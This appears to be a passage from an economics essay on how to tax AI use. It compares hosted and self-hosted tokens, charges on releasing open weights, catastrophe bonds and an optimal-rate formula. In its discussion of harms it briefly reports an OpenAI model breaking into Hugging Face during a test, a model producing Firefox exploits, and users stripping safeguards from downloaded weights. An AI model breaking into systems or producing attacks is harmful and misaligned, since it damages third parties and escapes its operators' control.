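It may be right to charge more than the token tax for self-hosted use, because without a hosting company's monitoring, each self-hosted token may cause more harm than a hosted one. If the expected harm were twice as large, the charge would be $4 million a month at a 50-cent tax, and the developer would not switch to an open release until the tax reached $1, the developer's entire margin.

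A lump sum at release would require the government to guess how many people will run the model and for how long. If self-hosted use stayed at 4 trillion tokens for two years, the total would be $48 million, but the developer would owe the same for a model that nobody adopted. The government could instead bill the developer each year based on surveys, but the developer would then owe an unknown amount for a product it can no longer withdraw. Exempting small models would spare universities and hobbyists, who publish most models and could not pay.

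In the United States, a charge on publishing weights would face the same free-speech objection as a download fee, and the objection would probably be stronger because the charge would fall directly on the publisher.

### A bond or compulsory insurance

With a bond, investors would set the price of the risk instead of the government guessing it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for developers of advanced AI in general, modelled on those that insurers use for hurricanes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a yearly return for taking the risk. If a defined disaster occurs, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose some or all of it. Regulators could require this cover as a condition of a licence, as they do with nuclear plants.

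The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the money each year. Investors in new, hard-to-predict risks want several times the expected loss on top of that, here four to six times, so the developer would pay 2% plus 8% to 12%, or 10% to 14% a year. If a government applied this to open releases and required, for example, a $200 million bond, the developer would pay $20 million to $28 million a year, or about $2 million a month, close to the charge in the illustration.

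The cost is five to seven times the expected loss of $4 million a year, so if the 2% is right, a compulsory bond would discourage publication far more than a corrective charge for the same harm. Nobody knows whether it is right. AI Frontiers argues that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume.

The market may also be too small at first. If five leading developers each paid about $10 million a year, their payments would support $350 million to $500 million of cover for the whole industry. A $200 million bond for one open model would use about half of that.

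Open models cause two further difficulties. Under the proposal, a developer with better safety practices would pay investors less, but it cannot improve copies of its model that people already have, so the incentive works only before release. The bond also has to pay out when something goes wrong, and it would be hard to prove in court that a criminal used a particular developer's weights, especially if somebody had modified them. Investors could instead pay once AI losses across the industry pass a set level. This would avoid that dispute but, as AI Frontiers acknowledges, weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

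Ordinary liability insurance has a bigger problem, because insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to base prices on, and a single disaster could cost more than any one insurer can pay.

### Reaching a foreign developer

How well a charge at release works depends on the government's power over the developer. The EU generally requires non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but it exempts open models that do not pose a systemic risk. Some companies are easy to find even without this requirement. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark names an Irish subsidiary, Meta Platforms Ireland, as the model's provider in the EU. Meta also sells a great deal of advertising in Europe and would be unlikely to give that up to avoid a charge of a few million euros a month.

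A specialised developer would lose less by leaving the taxing country. With a 50-cent tax, the developer in the illustration would keep $2 million a month of profit there after publishing. If the government demanded $4 million, the developer would do better to stop selling there, unless it had other business in the country. The government would then collect neither the charge nor the tax on the remaining sales, and people could still download the weights.

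The government could hold every company in a corporate group liable, which would include Alibaba's cloud business as well as the part that develops its Qwen models. It could also refuse government contracts to a developer that had not paid, or forbid local hosting companies to sell access to its model. A hosting ban would seriously threaten a developer that wants its model widely used, but it would also move some customers from hosted use, which is taxed, to self-hosting, which is not.

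Developers with no business in the country could ignore the charge, which leads to the strongest argument against it. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that American policymakers' suspicion of open models after 2022 discouraged developers from publishing and helped China take the lead. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, and do not measure the effect. Still, the direction is plausible, because a charge at release raises the income a developer needs to publish profitably.

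If only domestic developers and large multinationals paid the charge, users who wanted free weights could switch to Chinese models that are slightly better or slightly worse, and self-hosted use might hardly fall. The charge would do more good if it applied to a model well ahead of every open one, because users would have no substitute for several months. A government could charge only for models clearly stronger than the best weights already available. The American export rule of January 2025 set a similar threshold for its controls on closed models.

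### Leaked and anonymous weights

Someone may also release weights without the developer's permission, as happened with Meta's first Llama model in 2023. The developer gains little from such a leak, so a charge would not affect its decision to release, but it would affect how carefully it guards the files. The law could treat a leak as a release unless the developer showed that it had met a set security standard. Without a rule like this, a company could avoid the charge by letting an employee "leak" the model.

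A country cannot bill an anonymous publisher, but most of a commercial developer's income from publishing depends on people knowing whose model it is. Customers need to know whom to hire and which cloud service to use, and investors need to know which company to invest in. A developer that hid its name to save $2 million a month would lose much of the $72 million that made publishing worthwhile.

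Some people publish models for reasons other than money, including thieves, activists and governments that want to weaken a rival's AI companies. They would publish with or without a tax on hosted use, and a charge at release would not stop them.

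## How high should the tax be if self-hosted use stays untaxed?

The tax on hosted use should usually be lower than the harm that hosted use causes. Some customers who leave their provider because of the tax will run a model themselves, and the harm from that use cancels part of the benefit. If self-hosted use is several times as harmful as hosted use, even a small tax only on hosted use could increase total harm. The rate should be lower still if the tax makes harmful releases of weights more likely. Nobody has measured how much use would move to self-hosting, how harmful that use would be, or how much harm a release would do.

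### Finding the best rate

Let h be the expected harm to other people from a million hosted tokens, and s the harm from a million self-hosted tokens. When the tax reduces hosted use, users generate a share D of the lost tokens on their own machines instead. Suppose h is $1.00, s is $2.00, D is 0.3, and the tax is already 40 cents per million tokens.

The government now raises the tax by a cent, and hosted use falls by 100 million tokens. Users give up 70 million of these and move the other 30 million to self-hosted models. The harm from hosted use falls by $100 and the harm from self-hosted use rises by $60, so other people are $40 better off.

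The customers who left are worse off. They were only just willing to pay the 40 cents, so anyone who gave up the tokens lost about 40 cents of value per million beyond what the tokens cost to supply. Anyone who switched to a server now spends about 40 cents more per million than the hosted service cost before tax. The loss on 100 million tokens is $40, the same as other people's gain, so the government has no reason to raise the tax further. In general, the best rate is

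t = h − Ds

A government that ignored self-hosting would charge the full $1.00. This table shows the best rate for other values of D and s, with h still at $1.00.

| Share that becomes self-hosted (D) | s = $0.50 | s = $1 | s = $2 | s = $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $0.98 | $0.95 | $0.90 | $0.80 |
| 0.3 | $0.85 | $0.70 | $0.40 | −$0.20 |
| 0.6 | $0.70 | $0.40 | −$0.20 | −$1.40 |

A negative rate is a subsidy. If D is 0.3 and s is $4, driving away 100 million hosted tokens prevents $100 of harm from hosted use and causes $120 from self-hosted use, so the government should pay people to stay with their providers. But I would expect people to abuse such a subsidy. DeepSeek's V4-Pro can cost as little as 1.2 cents per million tokens, so with a subsidy of 20 cents per million, anyone could buy tokens they don't need and collect about 17 times what they paid. In these cases, the practical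 choice is to leave hosted use untaxed until the government can charge for self-hosted use as well.

Because D counts tokens rather than customers, it can be larger than the share of customers who switch. Someone who has paid for a server can run extra tokens for little more than the cost of electricity. If the customers who switch account for 30% of the lost tokens and then double their use, D rises from 0.3 to 0.6. With s at $2, the best rate falls from a 40-cent tax to a 20-cent subsidy.

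The formula also assumes that sellers pass the whole tax on to customers, and that the government values a dollar of revenue no more than a dollar held by anyone else. A government short of money might reasonably set a higher tax.

### Earlier work on taxes with gaps

A tax on one product can influence the use of another. Green and Sheshinski (1976), in *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, found that if a government cannot tax a harmful product directly, taxing or subsidizing its substitutes or complements may be a partial remedy. They also gave an example in which the best policy used only taxes or subsidies on related products, even though a direct tax was available.

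The closest match in recent work is about carbon taxes. When a country can tax its own polluters but not those abroad, some production moves abroad. Kay (2025), in *Pollution Taxes and Clean Subsidies in an Open Economy*, shows that if the country has no other policy, its best tax is the harm from pollution multiplied by one minus the leakage rate. The leakage rate is the extra pollution abroad for each tonne avoided at home. In the AI example, $60 of new harm for every $100 avoided is a leakage rate of 0.6, which gives the same 40 cents.

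When foreign producers are much dirtier than domestic ones, the leakage rate can exceed one. Kay finds that the country may then do best to subsidise its own polluters. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2008) similarly finds that regulating only the cleaner producers in an industry can leave total emissions higher than no regulation would.

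Tobacco adds a useful detail, because governments tax both products. In Allcott and Rafkin (2020), in *Optimal Regulation of E-cigarettes*, the concern is that a tax on vaping might send people back to smoking, which is more harmful. Their formula subtracts only the part of the harm from smoking that cigarette taxes do not already cover. For AI, if self-hosted use bears an average charge of a per million tokens, the best rate on hosted use becomes

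t = h − D(s − a)

Taxing businesses that self-host would allow a higher tax on hosted use, even if some self-hosters paid nothing. Suppose the government audits these businesses and collects an average of $1 per million self-hosted tokens, including tokens on which no one pays tax. With D at 0.3, the best rate on hosted use rises from 40 cents to 70 cents if s is $2. If s is $4, the best rate goes from a 20-cent subsidy to a 10-cent tax. D would probably fall too, because users would save less money by switching to self-hosting.

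### Untaxed home production

Self-hosting resembles cooking at home, which competes with restaurants even though the cook's work is untaxed. Kleven, Richter and Sorensen (2000) argue in *Optimal Taxation with Household Production* that the tax system should favour services that people can easily replace with their own work. They find that home production calls for a relatively low rate on such services, even where a uniform tax would otherwise be best.

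In Korinek and Lockwood's example, a tax on all purchases raises the price of a dishwasher but does not tax the time spent washing dishes by hand, so some households wash by hand although the machine would be more efficient. They also note that if sellers of some goods evade a uniform tax, its real burden is no longer uniform. In the AI formula, D should likewise include customers who move to a foreign provider that ignores the border adjustment, with s set at the harm from that provider's service.

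These arguments are about taxes that raise revenue, so they apply only partly to an AI risk tax. Under a pure revenue tax, every switch is a waste because there is no harm to prevent. With an AI risk tax, if self-hosted use were harmless, s would be zero and the best rate would be the full $1.00, however many people switched. Switching would be worthwhile whenever running their own model cost less than an extra $1.00 per million tokens, because it would prevent $1.00 of harm. Home production alone is therefore no reason to cut a corrective tax.

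The waste from a tax distortion grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so a tax of $1.00 would waste about four times as much as one of 50 cents. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect this waste to matter more if AI shrinks wages and governments come to rely on taxing consumption. As a partial remedy, they propose taxing goods that people use together with the untaxed one.

For self-hosted AI, those goods are servers and graphics cards. A levy on a server affects only the decision to buy it, but for large firms that decision determines D. The levy therefore works better as protection for a token tax than as a replacement for one.

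### When a small increase moves many customers

D probably varies with the tax rate. In the earlier example of a server that produces at most 20 billion tokens a month, a customer paying 68 cents per million tokens would save nothing by self-hosting until the tax passed 62 cents. Above that rate, every customer large enough to keep a server busy would have a reason to switch to self-hosting.

Suppose h is $1.00, s is $2, and D is 0.05 when the tax is below 62 cents and 0.5 when it is above. The formula gives 90 cents for any tax below 62 cents, so the government should raise the tax. It gives zero for any tax above 62 cents, so the government should cut it. The best rate is therefore 62 cents, the point above which customers would start to leave in large numbers.

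Real customers pay different prices and have different servers, so the change would be more gradual. Still, knowing the cost of self-hosting would help a government more than a precise estimate of harm, as long as it was confident that the harm was well above the threshold. The government would also have to revise the rate as hardware became cheaper. If the cost of self-hosting fell from $1.30 to $1.00 per million tokens while the hosted price stayed at 68 cents, the threshold would drop to 32 cents.

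### Charging for harm and refunding by the token

A low flat rate also gives hosting companies no tax incentive to be more careful. At 40 cents per million tokens, a company that screens its customers pays the same as one that serves anybody.

The government could instead charge each company for the full harm its service causes and refund every company 60 cents per million tokens. The refund equals Ds, the harm from the use that would otherwise move.

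| Hosting company | Harm per million tokens | Refund | Net tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $0.70 | $0.60 | $0.10 |
| Average | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| Careless | $1.50 | $0.60 | $0.90 |

The average company pays the same 40 cents, but now any company that prevents a dollar of harm saves a dollar of tax. Kay's results are consistent with this. When a small country can also subsidise a clean alternative, its best tax on the dirty product and best subsidy for the clean one add up to the harm from pollution. The leakage rate affects only how that total is split between the tax and the subsidy.

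Holland (2012), in *Emissions taxes versus intensity standards*, reached a related conclusion about limits on pollution per unit of output. A firm can meet such a limit partly by producing more, so the limit works like a hidden subsidy to output. This subsidy is normally a defect, but with leakage it keeps production from moving elsewhere. Holland found that the limit can then do better than the best emissions tax. In an earlier version, *Taxes and Trading versus Intensity Standards* (2009), Holland also found that refunds in proportion to output do better than the limit because they are more flexible.

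Somebody would have to estimate the harm from each company's service, which would be difficult. Two tax rates might be manageable, with the lower one for companies that check who their customers are and cut off those who abuse the service. The refund should be the same for every company only if their customers are about equally likely to switch to self-hosting.

### If the tax also causes releases

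A tax on hosted use may occasionally tip a developer into publishing a model, although few developers are likely to be close enough to that decision. Let E be the net harm of such a release, meaning the harm people do with the weights minus the benefits others get from them. Let r be the rise in the chance of a release for each dollar of tax, and x the fall in hosted use for each dollar, in millions of tokens. The best rate is then

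t = h − Ds − Er/x

Suppose each dollar of tax cuts hosted use by 100 trillion tokens a year, so x is 100 million, and raises the chance of a release that year by one percentage point. If E is $1 billion, the extra expected harm is $10 million per dollar of tax. Dividing by x gives 10 cents per million tokens, which lowers the 40-cent rate from the first example to 30 cents. If E is $5 billion, the reduction is 50 cents and the best rate is a 10-cent subsidy. If the release would do more good than harm, E is negative and the tax should be higher than 40 cents. E must leave out the harm from self-hosted tokens that D already counts, or the government would subtract the same harm twice.

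This term matters even for a small country. Its tax hardly affects any developer, but it also removes very little hosted use. A country with a hundredth of the market has roughly a hundredth of the effect on both r and x, so the ratio barely changes. Kay makes a similar point about small economies and carbon.

A small country can ignore most of the term only if it ignores harm to foreigners. Weights published because of its tax are available everywhere, and perhaps only 1% of the $1 billion in harm would fall on its residents. If it counted only that share, it would reduce the tax by a tenth of a cent. The same free-riding makes national carbon taxes too low, but here it makes the tax too high.

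### Whether self-hosted use does more harm

The formula depends on the harm from users who switch to self-hosting because of the tax. They may be very different from the average or worst self-hosted users, whom much of the argument over open weights is about.

Suppose businesses account for 90% of self-hosted tokens and cause $1.20 of harm per million, while criminals account for the other 10% and cause $30 per million. Criminals who already avoid hosting companies do not move because of a token tax. If everyone who moves is a business, s is $1.20, and with D at 0.3 the best rate is a tax of 64 cents. Using the average harm across all self-hosted tokens, $4.08, would instead call for a subsidy of 22 cents.

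A law firm that moves its contract summaries from a hosting company to its own server loses some protection. The hosting company can no longer notice if someone steals the firm's password and uses the account to write malicious software, and the firm has to install its own security updates. But its confidential documents stay in the building, and it may be running the same open model as before. For this kind of user, I would guess that s is somewhat higher than h, but nowhere near four times as high.

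The gap is probably wider for a company that lets agents operate its computer systems. A good hosting company might spot an agent attacking somebody else's network and stop it, while a small firm with its own server might not notice for days. But hosted and closed models also carry risk. OpenAI's own model broke into Hugging Face during a test, even though its weights were private.

Most of the familiar arguments about open weights belong in E, because they concern what happens once a model is public. The first argument for a high E is that users can often remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. GLM-5.3 produced working Firefox attacks for about $1,000 each, which suggests that the abilities at stake are no longer trivial. Nobody can recall a public model that turns out to be more dangerous than its developer believed, whereas a hosting company can change or withdraw its service the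 same day.

The case for a low or negative E rests on scrutiny, competition and defence. Outsiders with the weights can examine how a model works and repeat a test years later on the same version, whereas a provider can alter or retire a hosted model at any time. The Stanford-led study of more than 20 local models shows how much outsiders can test, but not that the testing prevented any harm.

The evidence on competition is better, since Kimi K3 went on sale at half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lower prices benefit customers, but they also lead people to use more AI. If a million tokens cause $1.00 of harm, someone who starts using AI only because it became cheap may do more harm than the use is worth to them.

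The best evidence that open-weight models help defenders is that Hugging Face needed one to investigate the same break-in after hosted models had blocked the work. This is a single incident, but safeguards that cannot distinguish an investigator from an attacker will obstruct both.

Timing limits both the harms and the benefits that count toward E. Open models trail the best closed ones by about half a year, so a release usually brings forward something that other developers would soon have published anyway. If a model's weights would cause $2 billion of net harm a year, and an equally capable open model would otherwise have appeared six months later, the release is responsible for about $1 billion. But the lost time could matter more than anything else about a release if the model has a dangerous ability that defenders need those six months to prepare for.

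The US Commerce Department's reason for leaving published weights out of its January 2025 export rule implies that E was negative for the models of that period. The department weighed arguments rather than measuring E, and open models have become much more capable since.

### What anyone has measured

No one has estimated D for AI, because no country has a token tax to study. The comparison of hosted prices and server costs suggests that D is low for large models at a tax of 50 cents, but it is weak evidence about apps that would switch to small models on customers' phones. Market-share figures for open models don't help much either, since most count hosted use.

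Allcott and Rafkin's work on vaping shows what a proper estimate would involve, and how uncertain it might remain. They started with sales data from about 27,000 stores from 2013 to 2017, when 11 American states, counties or cities introduced or changed e-cigarette taxes. Simple comparisons suggested that people replaced vaping with smoking in response to the taxes. Once they allowed for trends that had begun before the tax changes, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

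They then tried another method, using surveys with 7.4 million responses. Some groups, such as young adults and men, vape more than others. If vaping replaced smoking, smoking should have fallen faster in those groups once e-cigarettes became popular. It did not, and they concluded that on average vaping neither replaces nor encourages smoking to any significant degree.

An economist could do something similar for AI by using corporate spending records to check whether a provider's customers start renting servers after it raises its prices. The economist would also need a survey to learn whether those customers run language models on the servers. Once a tax existed, the government could also raise it in steps and ask customers who leave where they went.

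Allcott and Rafkin asked experts how harmful vaping is compared with smoking. The 137 who replied thought on average that it was 37% as harmful, but the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 60%. In their average simulation, the best tax was $3.73 per millilitre of liquid, about twice the usual rate of $1.74. If vaping was only 5% as harmful as smoking and replaced it more readily than in their preferred estimates, the best policy was a subsidy of $2.65.

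Experts on AI would probably disagree even more, but to work out the discount they would only need to estimate the ratio of the two harms, s/h, because the percentage reduction in the tax is D multiplied by that ratio. With D at 0.3, a ratio between 1 and 3 means charging between 70% and 10% of h. That range is wide, but it rules out a subsidy. The dollar value of h remains as uncertain as it would be for any AI risk tax.

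E is the hardest of the three to measure. Large accidents are rare, investigators may never learn which weights an attacker used, and the benefits of publication are spread over thousands of users who do not report them. A survey could collect expert opinions about E, but the experts may disagree even on whether it is positive.
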